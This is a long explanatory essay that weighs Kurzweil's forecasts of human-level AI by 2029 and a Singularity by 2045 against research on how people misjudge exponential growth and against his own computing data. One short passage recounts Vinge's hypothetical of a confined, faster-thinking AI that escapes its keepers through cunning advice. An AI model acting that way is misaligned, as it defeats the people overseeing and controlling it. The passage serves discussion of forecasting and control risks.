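# Can people predict rapidly accelerating AI? The case for and against Kurzweil's near-term singularity

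## What Kurzweil predicts and what "the singularity" means

On a podcast released on December 6, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) overtakes human intelligence and technology changes faster than people can follow. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Altman also said it is "hard to have a strong intuition" about what models can do, and how quickly, once they are much smarter than people, and that he could make no confident prediction about 2029.

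Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, has confidently predicted for more than twenty years that AI will reach human level by 2029. He also expects people to merge with far more powerful machines by 2045, an event he calls the Singularity. He argues that most people find these dates implausible because they extrapolate in straight lines, while technology grows exponentially.

### Kurzweil's two claims

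The date 2029 goes back to 1999, when Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* ("People will reach the singularity within 19 years"), Kurzweil tied human-level AI to a certain computing speed and expected computers to reach it in 2029. Kurzweil (2005) added a test to the claim in *The Singularity Is Near*, predicting that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In this test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil has a public bet on this prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

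Kurzweil has also put the claim much more broadly. As worded in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), it is that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human ...". This goes further than the usual idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. The difference between the two versions affects how the prediction is scored, because a machine could fool a judge in conversation and still be unable to run a laboratory or fix a boiler.

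Kurzweil's claim about 2045 concerns people as much as machines. In 2005 he defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. In his account, robots a few thousandths of a millimetre across would enter the brain's capillaries and connect its neurons to computers. A person's biological intelligence would stay the same while the machine part at least doubled every year, so after some years most of the person's thinking would be nonbiological.

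The predicted increase in human intelligence is less settled than its date. *Machines of Loving Grace* reproduces the prediction that people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045. itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) gives a millionfold increase by the same year.

Kurzweil repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) and has not changed them since. In September 2026, itmania.hu reported that he stood by 2029 and by a singularity less than two decades away. His short statement for Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) in November gave no dates, but described thinking machines as an extension of humanity that "will expand exponentially". Gefen (2026), in *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*, reported that he also predicts that by 2032 medicine will add at least one year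 of healthy life for every year a person lives. The scientists in that report were intrigued but far from convinced.

Of Kurzweil's two original claims, only the one about 2029 has even a rough test. The 2045 claim doesn't specify how to measure "irreversibly transformed," and Sanders noted that there is no agreed measurable threshold for the singularity, so two observers in 2045 could look at the same world and disagree about whether Kurzweil had been right.

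### Three meanings of "singularity"

Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a point where a quantity grows past every limit. For example, 1/x is 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001, and it has no value when x is zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where density becomes infinite in theory. The black hole is surrounded by an event horizon, a boundary that light cannot escape from inside. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to history in the 1950s. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled him speaking of ever faster technological progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

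Fisher and Severini (2025) count nine overlapping theories of the singularity in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of how people argue about the long-term future of AI. Kurzweil's is a theory of accelerating change. The writer Vernor Vinge described a horizon beyond which nobody can foresee events, and the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion. People often treat these as the same idea, although they differ on what can be predicted.

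Kurzweil thinks technological progress accelerates regularly enough to forecast. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that each stage of technology supplies the tools for building the next, so progress grows exponentially or faster. In his account, any single technology levels off, but another takes over and the overall curve continues. He traces this curve back through the whole of evolution, a much broader claim than a forecast about computers requires. People made predictions of this kind, with specific dates, before computers existed. Fisher and Severini describe how the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the doubling rate of coal extraction, and went on to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

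Kurzweil also thinks that people can say something about life after the Singularity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he recalled that in the 1980s he had found it difficult to look beyond the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, but that after twenty years of thought he felt able to. He wrote that people have "sufficient powers of abstraction" to make meaningful statements about that time. His main claim was that the new intelligence will still represent human civilization. Part of his reasoning is that people will become much smarter as they merge with their technology. That may be a reason to expect the people of 2050 to understand their own world, but it doesn't help anyone describe that world now.

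Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, drew the opposite conclusion about the aftermath. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University, described the singularity as the point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Its cause is intelligence greater than human, which might come from computers, networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He was more troubled by the prospect of a better kind of mind than a faster one. He suggested that a dog's mind, run very fast, might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching any human insight. People would be as limited as the dog compared with a better kind of mind. Vinge observed that science fiction writers had already noticed the problem, since their most careful extrapolations now ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

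Yet Vinge did predict when this would happen. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, relying largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He and Kurzweil therefore use much the same trend to predict the event, but they disagree about what comes after it. Vinge added that the trigger would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved, so his forecast gives a rough period rather than a precise moment.

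The intelligence explosion is the oldest of these ideas with a worked-out mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Researchers now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems.

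Good's argument is about what would follow if such a machine existed, and it implies nothing about when one would be built. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good also wrote that he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his sense of timing but doesn't affect his argument about the consequences.

The three ideas are hard to reconcile, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007. If Good is right, machines that can do all human intellectual work should make progress much faster than the earlier trend. Vinge expected the human era to end "shortly after" superhuman intelligence appears. Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 but expects the same trend to continue for another sixteen years before the Singularity. Anyone who accepts both the intelligence explosion and the 2029 date should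 therefore think 2045 too late, unless something, perhaps hardware or the slow work of connecting machines to brains, holds the explosion back.

Everyday use of the word is looser than these definitions. Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, wrote that "we are past the event horizon". In July 2026 he claimed that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). By December he was saying that humanity was on the eve of it, and no single definition makes all three statements true in the order he made them.

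### Four shapes of growth

Much of the dispute is about what kind of curve technology follows. In the table, each quantity starts at 1, and t counts equal periods, such as years or decades.

| Shape | Formula | Values at t = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | x(t) = x₀ + a · t | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Exponential | x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T) | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 |
| Hyperbolic | x(t) = x₀ · S / (S − t) | 1, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2, 2.7, 4, 8 |
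| S-curve | x(t) = L / (1 + (L/x₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/T)) | 1, 2, 3.9, 7.5, 13.9, 24.4, 39.3, 56.4 |

Here x₀ is the starting value. Linear growth adds a fixed amount a each period, in this case 1. Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor each period, and T is the time it takes to double, which is one period in the table.

In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. With S = 8, the first doubling takes four periods, the next takes two, the next one, and the next half a period. Infinitely many doublings fit before t = 8, where the formula divides by zero. Of the four, only hyperbolic growth has a singularity in the mathematical sense. It is also the least conspicuous for a long time, staying at or below the straight line in the table through t = 7.

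The S-curve has a ceiling L, set at 100 here. Its first four values are almost the same as the exponential's. Someone who measured only that far, with ordinary measurement error, could not tell whether growth would keep doubling or start to level off over the next few periods. Vinge wrote that if brains turned out to compute far more than most researchers believed, hardware improvement might level off early in the 2000s, and the runaway would never come.

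Despite its name, Kurzweil's Singularity involves exponential growth, which never becomes infinite. He explains the word with the function 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero, but he says that growth rates "remain finite, although extraordinarily large", and that the Singularity will look like a break in history only to people who have not merged with machines. For information technology he claims "double" exponential growth, in which the exponent also grows exponentially, as in the series 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. This is still finite on every date, so the curve alone cannot single out 2045, and Kurzweil has to choose a level of computing power that he thinks is enough. An exponential curve also has no "knee", his term for the place where growth suddenly becomes noticeable. It grows by the same factor over every equal interval, and the apparent bend moves when someone redraws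 the graph on another scale.

One of Kurzweil's favourite examples shows how much a forecast depends on the shape of the curve. A Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating machines built from molecules were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they might need a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but he argued that the rate doubles every decade, so the work would take only 25 calendar years. His figure is right if the first decade runs at twice the current rate and yields 20 years of progress, the second runs at four times and yields 40, and half of the third runs at eight times and yields the last 40. If the rate instead climbs smoothly from its present level, the answer is about 30 years, which is still far less than 100. The weak point is the premise that the rate doubles, because nobody can directly measure "a year of progress".

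### What there is to predict

An AI forecaster may try to predict when machines will acquire some ability, what abilities a future system will have, or what a particular system will do in a particular situation. Someone who is good at one of these kinds of prediction may not be good at another.

Kurzweil's claim about 2029 is a prediction of a date, and cases like computer chess encourage him. He recalls that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, was scornful of chess programs in 1992. Computing power kept doubling each year, and a computer beat Kasparov five years later. Predicting a date this way requires a steady trend and a good idea of the level it must reach for the ability to appear. That level was fairly easy to judge for chess, because players have ratings and a match has a winner, but general AI has no such scale.

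Altman mostly struggles to intuit what future AI will be able to do. He suggested that coming models might produce nanobots, space elevators and an end to the common cold, though he conceded that experts disagree widely about how far AI can speed up biology, where experiments are slow and data limited. A curve of computing power gives little guidance about such abilities because it shows only calculations per second, and nobody knows how much computation a cure would take.

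Predicting how an AI will behave is a separate problem. The builders of a strong chess program can expect it to win without knowing its moves in advance. If they could always name its next move, they would play as well as it does. Vinge applied similar reasoning to a captive mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers. He argued that over some years of its own time, it would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. He was confident that it would escape, but he did not know what the advice would be. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports a related worry. Altman called for limits on how fast AI may improve itself, saying that things people cannot understand may be harder for them to control.

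## How well people judge exponential growth

Kurzweil's explanation of why people doubt his dates starts from the claim that people extrapolate exponential growth in straight lines. Psychologists have tested this claim since the 1970s. They call the tendency to underestimate exponential growth when judging it by intuition "exponential growth bias".

These experiments mostly support Kurzweil when people estimate how large a growing quantity will become, but people are much better at estimating when it will reach a given size. This is a problem for his argument, because people who find his 2029 prediction implausible are judging when something will happen.

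### Continuing a series of numbers

Wagenaar and Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on the bias in 1975. They showed people exponentially growing numbers or graphs and asked them to continue the growth by intuition. A 1977 follow-up, Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarized the result in a formula. If a quantity multiplied by e^b every year, where e is about 2.718 and b sets the speed, people answered as if it multiplied by α · e^(βb). An unbiased person would have α = 1 and β = 1. For most subjects, β was about 0.20 for numbers and 0.04 for graphs, so they accounted for only a small part of the growth.

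Timmers and Wagenaar give the example of an index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 from 1971 to 1975. It grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, and at that rate it reaches 22,026 in 1980. A person with α = 1 and β = 0.20 would multiply the last value by only 1.22 a year and predict about 400 for 1980. Extending a straight line through the last two values gives 613.

The 1975 experiment is a weak foundation for the field. In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) called it "seriously flawed" and warned researchers not to repeat its errors, since they cite it more and more often.

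When an experiment shows people only a series of numbers, they aren't told that the series is exponential, and they can't establish it from the numbers alone. In the example above, a fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through all five values but gives 4,353 for 1980, a fifth of the "correct" answer. Rounding also obscures the pattern, since the index appears to grow by factors of 2.3, 2.9, 2.75 and 2.7 in successive years. A subject who answered 4,353 would have made no mistake in arithmetic or logic, yet the experimenter would record a large underestimate.

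People who watch AI are in much the same position, because they have to guess the rule from some past values. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, found that longer series didn't help people extrapolate exponential growth.

Presenting growth as a falling series did help. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students at Utrecht 21 such series, for example 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and allowed 30 seconds for each. One group had to predict the value five years later. The median student's β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter gave essentially correct answers. Timmers and Wagenaar had hoped to find a way of presenting growth that "the average man in the street" could follow. A government could, for example, report population growth as the shrinking area of land per person.

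The students' predictions for falling series are also evidence against the idea that people literally extend straight lines. The series above drops by 694 in its last year, so a straight line would take it below zero a year later, but the students predicted too slow a fall. Timmers and Wagenaar concluded that straight-line extrapolation could not explain these answers. Wagenaar and Timmers preferred the explanation that people apply a constant growth factor that is too small.

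Psychologists have not agreed on why people underestimate exponential growth. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, called the underestimation well documented but the mental process behind it unclear. He assumed that people recognise exponential growth but misjudge its speed, while his opponent, Jones, argued that they fit simpler curves. If Keren was right, many people who underestimate a trend already know that it is accelerating. Telling them so will not help much, because what they need is a better estimate of the rate.

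### When people know the growth rate

Later experiments with different designs found the same underestimation as the 1975 study. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) stated the growth rule so that participants did not have to guess it. In March 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, they told 459 students at Swiss universities about an imaginary country with 974 infections. They excluded students of mathematics, science and engineering, and asked the rest not to use calculators.

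Some students read that infections grew by 26% a day, and others that they doubled every three days, which is the same rate. Some had to estimate the number of infections after 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million. Each student also answered a version with slower growth, of 9% a day or a doubling every eight days.

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given the daily growth rate | Median answer, given the doubling time |
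|---|---|---|---|
| Infections after 30 days, fast growth | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Infections after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Days until 1,000,000 infections, fast growth | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Days until 1,000,000 infections, slow growth | 80 | 90 | 80 |

The fast-growth question about numbers produced the largest errors. Of the students who knew the daily rate, 90% gave too low a figure, compared with 67% of those who knew the doubling time. Growth from 974 to the correct answer of about a million takes about ten doublings. The median answer was 15,000 among students who knew the daily rate, which is about four doublings, and 256,000 among those who knew the doubling time, which is about eight. Straight-line growth, which adds 26% of the original 974 every day, gives about 8,600, so the typical student who knew the daily rate was much closer to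 a straight line than to the correct answer.

Students were much more accurate when asked about time. With linear growth at the same starting pace, infections would take almost eleven years to reach a million, but the median student said 30 days. That answer may have been lucky, since a month is a natural guess, but in the slow version the correct answer was 80 days and the medians were 80 and 90. Timmers and Wagenaar had found something similar in the 1970s, when they asked a second group in which year a falling series would reach a certain level. The correct answer was always 1980, and even a student who did worse than three quarters of the group answered between 1980 and 1982.

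Part of the reason is arithmetical. Someone who mistakes a doubling time of three days for four will underestimate infections after 30 days by a factor of almost six, but will put the millionth infection only ten days too late. An error in the rate compounds in the quantity but changes the time only in proportion. That doesn't explain everything, because fewer students underestimated the growth at all when the question was about time. In the fast version, 42% of those who knew the daily rate and 21% of those who knew the doubling time overestimated how long it would take to reach a million infections.

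These results weaken Kurzweil's explanation but don't refute it. Schonger and Sele gave participants the growth rate and the level to reach. A person who wonders whether 2029 is plausible has neither, and may well start by imagining how capable AI will be in a few years, a kind of question people answer badly.

People also misjudge the effect of slowing growth. Schonger and Sele asked students how many infections the country would avoid within 30 days by moving from the fast rate to the slow one. The correct answer is about 985,000, but the median answer was 8,600 among students who knew the growth rates and 82,000 among those who knew the doubling times. Students asked how much time the country would gain did well again, with medians of 60 and 50 days against a correct answer of about 50.

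### Real events and graphs

The Swiss scenario was imaginary, but people also misjudged the real epidemic spreading at the time. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to estimate the country's coronavirus cases on each of the past five days, March 17 to 21. On average, they underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7%. They overestimated the cases for the first three days and underestimated them for the last two, so their average estimates formed nearly a straight line.

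This test measured memory rather than prediction, and some participants may not have followed the figures. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, which Lammers and colleagues connect with President Trump's public remarks playing down the virus. People's answers seem to have depended on what they had heard about the epidemic as well as on how they handled numbers, and the same could easily be true of a subject as contested as AI.

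In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend straight and exponential trends on graphs, either by pointing to a position or by naming a number. People extended the straight trends precisely and with little bias, but they often underestimated the exponential ones. The problem is therefore specific to exponential growth, not a general inability to extend a line.

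The scale of the graph also matters. On an ordinary axis, each equal step adds the same amount, as in 200, 400 and 600. On a logarithmic axis, each equal step multiplies by the same factor, as in 10, 100 and 1,000, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. Charts of computing power commonly use a logarithmic axis because the values span too wide a range to fit on an ordinary one.

*Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023) compared logarithmic and linear axes with 95 students in Vilnius. About half studied computer science and the rest studied foreign languages. The students saw invented COVID-19 curves for three countries and had to say which of two countries the third would come to resemble. With the logarithmic axis, 96% answered correctly, compared with 60% with the linear one.

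When the students had to estimate a future number, however, they guessed too low on the ordinary axis and too high on the logarithmic one. Only 42% could read a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic axis, which is about 300, and many said 500. On the ordinary axis, 86% read the same value correctly. The computer science students at first did no better than the language students, but they learned more from a short lesson given to both groups. A logarithmic chart can therefore help people see that a trend is exponential and still mislead them about its future values.

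### Knowing about the bias and correcting it

People can recognize that others underestimate exponential growth and still underestimate it themselves. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), 83% of the students who estimated the number of infections from the daily growth rate believed that most other participants had answered too low, as did 91% of those who were given the doubling time. They were right about the others, but most of them had also answered too low.

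*Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which people were also overconfident about their ability to answer questions involving exponential growth, even with a spreadsheet. Levy and Tasoff use this overconfidence to explain why people with exponential-growth bias seek so little help with financial decisions.

Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, distinguished arithmetic mistakes from misunderstandings of the problem. Help with arithmetic does little for people who set up the wrong calculation, and the participants could not tell when this applied to them. They found that the amount participants would pay for the help was almost unrelated to how much it would benefit them.

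Specific help corrects this bias better than general awareness does. In a second experiment, Lammers and colleagues gave some participants a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine the virus spreading at a constant pace. This reduced but did not eliminate the bias. The warning also mentioned that cases were doubling every three days, so that fact may explain part of the improvement.

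Their third experiment avoids this ambiguity. All the participants learned the same two facts, the current number of infections and the doubling time, and then estimated the number of infections 15 days later. Those who first had to work through the doublings one at a time, by estimating four intermediate values three days apart, gave final answers 173% higher than the others did.

Participants who received help in these two experiments also became more willing to support social distancing. Kurzweil also complains that misjudging growth gives people wrong opinions about what is coming, and this result is the closest these experiments come to confirming that. But the experiments concerned an epidemic that was already in the news, its doubling time was known from health statistics, and nobody had to decide what would count as an infection.

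### A five-year example

Suppose that some measure of AI ability goes from 1 to 2 in six months. Someone who expects linear growth adds 1 every six months and predicts 11 after five years, while someone who expects steady doubling predicts 1,024 after ten doublings. Both forecasts fit the first six months, but the second is about 93 times the first.

Correct arithmetic removes this error, but a forecast can still be wrong because nobody knows the doubling time exactly. If the doubling time is T months, the value grows by a factor of 2^(60/T) in five years.

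| Assumption | Value after five years | Time until the value reaches 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 every six months | 11 | more than 500 years |
| Doubles every twelve months | 32 | 10 years |
| Doubles every eight months | 181 | 6 years and 8 months |
| Doubles every six months | 1,024 | 5 years |

A small measurement error early on is enough to confuse these doubling times. After six months, a quantity that doubles every eight months has grown to 1.68 times its starting value, and one that doubles every twelve months has grown to 1.41 times. Someone who measured 2 instead of 1.68 would be 19% too high at that point. They would infer a doubling time of six months, and their forecast for five years after the start would be more than five times the true value.

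This uncertainty can be as large as the bias. The median Swiss student who knew the doubling time missed about two doublings out of ten. A forecaster who made the same error here would answer 256 instead of 1,024, which is far too low if the doubling time is six months but too high if it is eight months. A person with poor intuition may therefore get closer to the truth than a careful analyst who has measured the trend slightly wrong.

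Predicted dates are less sensitive than predicted values to the doubling time, as the last column shows. Across the doubling times in the table, the values differ by a factor of 32, but the time needed to reach a given level differs only by a factor of two. Dates are also not very sensitive to the required level. If the level is ten times higher than the forecaster thought, a quantity that doubles every six months needs only another 20 months to reach it. This helps anyone who predicts dates from exponential trends, as Kurzweil does, but only while the doubling continues.

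### Limits of the argument

The experiments tested unaided intuition. Schonger and Sele asked their students not to calculate, and Timmers and Wagenaar told theirs not to use formal rules. A researcher who fits a curve to data and extends it on a computer will not make the same mistake, although Levy and Tasoff's result about spreadsheets is a reason for doubt. To find out whether trained forecasters have underestimated AI, one has to check their records instead.

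The bias is also not evidence that AI improves exponentially. The researchers chose exponential growth for these experiments. They told their subjects that infections double every three days, or asked what would happen "if nothing will stop this decreasing trend". Outside the laboratory, something often does stop the trend, and finding out whether that has happened in AI requires measuring AI systems. A critic who thinks that AI progress is slowing may be wrong, but holding that view is not evidence of bias.

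The imaginary epidemic also illustrates the opposite error, which is to assume that exponential growth will continue indefinitely. If cases keep doubling every three days, the 974 infections become about a million after 30 days and exceed the population of the Earth after about ten weeks. That is impossible, because the virus runs out of people to infect and the curve flattens into an S shape. Schonger and Sele note that nearly all exponential processes reach a capacity limit, so S-shaped models may suit the long run better.

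The best-known story about exponential growth also involves a limit. A ruler agrees to reward the inventor of chess with one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on up to the sixty-fourth. People tell the story to show how badly the ruler judged doubling. The full reward comes to 2⁶⁴ − 1 grains, far more than the world's harvest, so the doubling would have had to stop before the last square, and an adviser who predicted this would have been right.

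People who extend a curve too straight can underestimate a technology whose progress is accelerating and overestimate one whose progress is slowing. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 27 students pairs of curves and asked which would reach the edge of the graph first. In each pair, one curve started slowly and grew steeper, while the other started steeply and flattened out. Both would reach the edge at the same time, but the students chose the flattening curve in 67% of their answers.

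A person who finds Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI implausible may be showing exponential growth bias, may expect growth to slow, or may think human-level AI requires more than Kurzweil supposes. The only way to tell which is to ask what doubling time the person assumes, how long they expect it to hold, and what level they think AI has to reach. Kurzweil's forecast also depends on his answers to these questions.

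## How Kurzweil arrives at 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil answers all three of these questions with numbers. He expects the computing power a dollar buys to double in less and less time throughout the century. He sets the level that machines must reach by estimating how many calculations a human brain performs per second. The 2045 date depends heavily on the shrinking doubling time. At the steady rate given in his 2024 book, computing would not reach the level he chose for 2045 until the 2070s.

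### The growth model

According to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, progress speeds up because each stage of technology helps create the next. In a 2001 essay, he used the law to estimate that the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

He also turned the idea into a small model of computing. In the model, V is the computing power that a fixed amount of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The clearest version appears in the appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), and begins with two assumptions:

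- V = c₁ · W
- dW/dt = c₂ · V

The first makes computing power proportional to knowledge. The second makes the speed at which knowledge grows, dW/dt, proportional to computing power, because engineers use computers to design computers. Together they give dW/dt = c₁c₂ · W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W₀ · e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the initial knowledge. The 2001 essay left out W₀ and defined knowledge as the sum of computing power since time zero, so strictly W starts at zero and stays there.

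This version of the model has a constant doubling time. To make the doubling time shrink, Kurzweil added the money spent on computing, N, and assumed that it also grows exponentially:

- N = c₃ · e^(c₄t)
- dW/dt = c₂ · N · V

The solution is W = W₀ · exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) · e^(c₄t)]. This is a true double exponential.

The 2001 essay gives a different solution, V = Ca · (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), and mistakenly calls it a double exponential too. Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals Ca · Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). Its growth rate rises linearly instead of exponentially, so V grows much more slowly in the long run. The 2005 appendix has the correct solution.

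The algebra is correct, but the model assumes that twice as much computing always produces new knowledge twice as fast, however much people already know. This could fail if discoveries become harder to make. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to the square root of computing power, it would increase roughly as the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the one before. If it grew at a rate proportional to the square of computing power, it would become infinite on a finite date. In the appendix, Kurzweil rejects the squared case because finite matter and energy seem unable to hold infinite knowledge, but he doesn't consider the square-root case.

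Kurzweil calls his model conservative because separate inventions often multiply one another's effects. For example, a better circuit and a better wiring method can each double a computer's speed and together quadruple it. This is a fair point about the effects of inventions, but it doesn't show that people will keep making them at the same rate. The assumption about money also has a limit, because spending on computing can grow faster than the economy only until it makes up a large share of the economy.

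### The answer to the S-curve objection

Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth can run out of resources, and gives the example of rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. He also accepts that the silicon chip follows an S-curve. In 2001 he expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end no later than 2019.

To support his claim that successive technologies keep the overall curve going, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The earliest were electromechanical calculators, followed by machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits, so the growth began decades before Moore's law. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he added that the Great Depression, the two world wars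 and the Cold War had no visible effect on the curve.

Kurzweil says that technology, unlike a rabbit population, draws on resources that hardly run out. One is the growing set of tools that each generation leaves to the next, and the other is human ingenuity in changing markets. He concedes that physics limits how much matter and energy can compute, but he expects nobody to come near that limit this century.

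The history is good evidence that the trend can continue after one technology levels off. It is weaker evidence of the trend's speed, because a chain of S-curves can produce almost any overall shape. Suppose each technology improves computing a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, before it levels off. If each one lasts 15 years, computing doubles every 18 months. If the next two take 20 and 30 years, the doubling time rises to two years and then three, even though a new technology is ready each time the previous one levels off. Kurzweil's forecast requires each technology to improve computing faster than the last, and four past changes of technology are a small sample from which to infer that.

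Computing kept getting cheaper after 2001, but not in the way Kurzweil expected. He thought three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would take over in the 2010s. According to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), a newsletter essay that checks his forecast after twenty years, the most recent record holder in his data is a Google TPU from 2023. It is a chip specialised for neural networks, so the fifth technology in his sequence, the integrated circuit, was still in the lead.

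Kurzweil applies the law to technology in general, where the evidence is weaker. The *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* accuses him of choosing examples that fit and leaving out the many technologies that broke the pattern. *Halfway to the Singularity* mentions passenger aircraft, which fly about as fast as they did 70 years ago. It also shows that American productivity growth slowed between two 35-year periods, from 112% in 1950–1984 to 73% in 1985–2019. Fisher and Severini treat the law as a philosophy of history rather than a technical finding. If the law doesn't hold for technology in general, Kurzweil's forecast has to rely on the data about computers alone.

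### The fitted curve

According to Kurzweil's 2001 data, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year around 2000. He fitted a double exponential to these data, which simplifies to

S = 10^(6 · 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11),

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The formula gives about 10⁹ for 2000, 10¹⁶ for 2023 and 10²⁶ for 2049.

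The curve bends upward partly because it combines very different machines. Slow growth among mechanical calculators pulls the early part down, and unusually fast growth in the late 1990s, when chip makers were racing to beat their industry's published schedule, pulls the end up. The curve's shape alone doesn't show these causes, or that many engineers did not expect the pace to last and knew that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed.

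Kurzweil's twentieth-century data can't distinguish his double exponential from a curve whose growth rate rises in a straight line, as in the mistaken 2001 equation. If the two curves agree in 1900, 1950 and 2000, they stay within a factor of about 1.5 of each other for the whole century, which is far too close to separate them with data from 49 assorted machines. By 2045, however, the double exponential is more than 800 times higher. It reaches 10²⁶ in 2049, ten years before the other curve.

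Kurzweil also changed the kind of calculation he was counting. In a note in the 2001 essay, he explains that his figures from 2000 onward assume the simple calculations used in neural networks, which he reckoned were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. He made the change because he expected such calculations to dominate, and AI chips do now specialise in them. But by his own estimate, it makes the forecast about six years earlier without any improvement in the underlying technology.

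Kurzweil's later data do not follow the double exponential. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. That is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months, the rate he also gives elsewhere in the book. His formula predicts an increase of about 220,000 times over the same period. *Halfway to the Singularity* finds that $1,000 in 2023 bought about a hundredth of the 10¹⁶ calculations per second he had predicted.

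Prices have continued to fall exponentially for longer than many of Kurzweil's critics would have expected, but the doubling time has not shrunk below the one year he reported in 2001. He nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

### The calculation behind 2045

AI Impacts, a project that studies when advanced AI might arrive, reconstructs the 2045 date step by step in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times as much, so each year's new computers would perform 10²⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶, so those computers would equal all human brains combined, assuming a population of ten billion.

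He does not call this the Singularity, because he thinks it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A trillion dollars would then buy 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and he dates the Singularity to this point.

Between the two stages, the computing power that $1,000 buys grows by a factor of 10⁹, or about 30 doublings. If that happens between 2032 and 2045, computing power must double every five months. Kurzweil's own curve is slower throughout this period, with a doubling time of about ten months in 2030 and eight in 2045. In the appendix, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second around 2049, not 2045. For 2045, the formula gives a yearly output about 25 million times the capacity of all human brains, rather than a billion times.

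Part of the discrepancy comes from using 10¹⁷ as the figure for 2032, which is too low. The formula gives about 10¹⁹, and Kurzweil also thought that special chips and idle computers on the internet might raise the early figure to 10²⁰. Getting from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ takes only 20 doublings, or one every eight months. This makes his argument more coherent, but that rate is still twice as fast as the one he reports in 2024.

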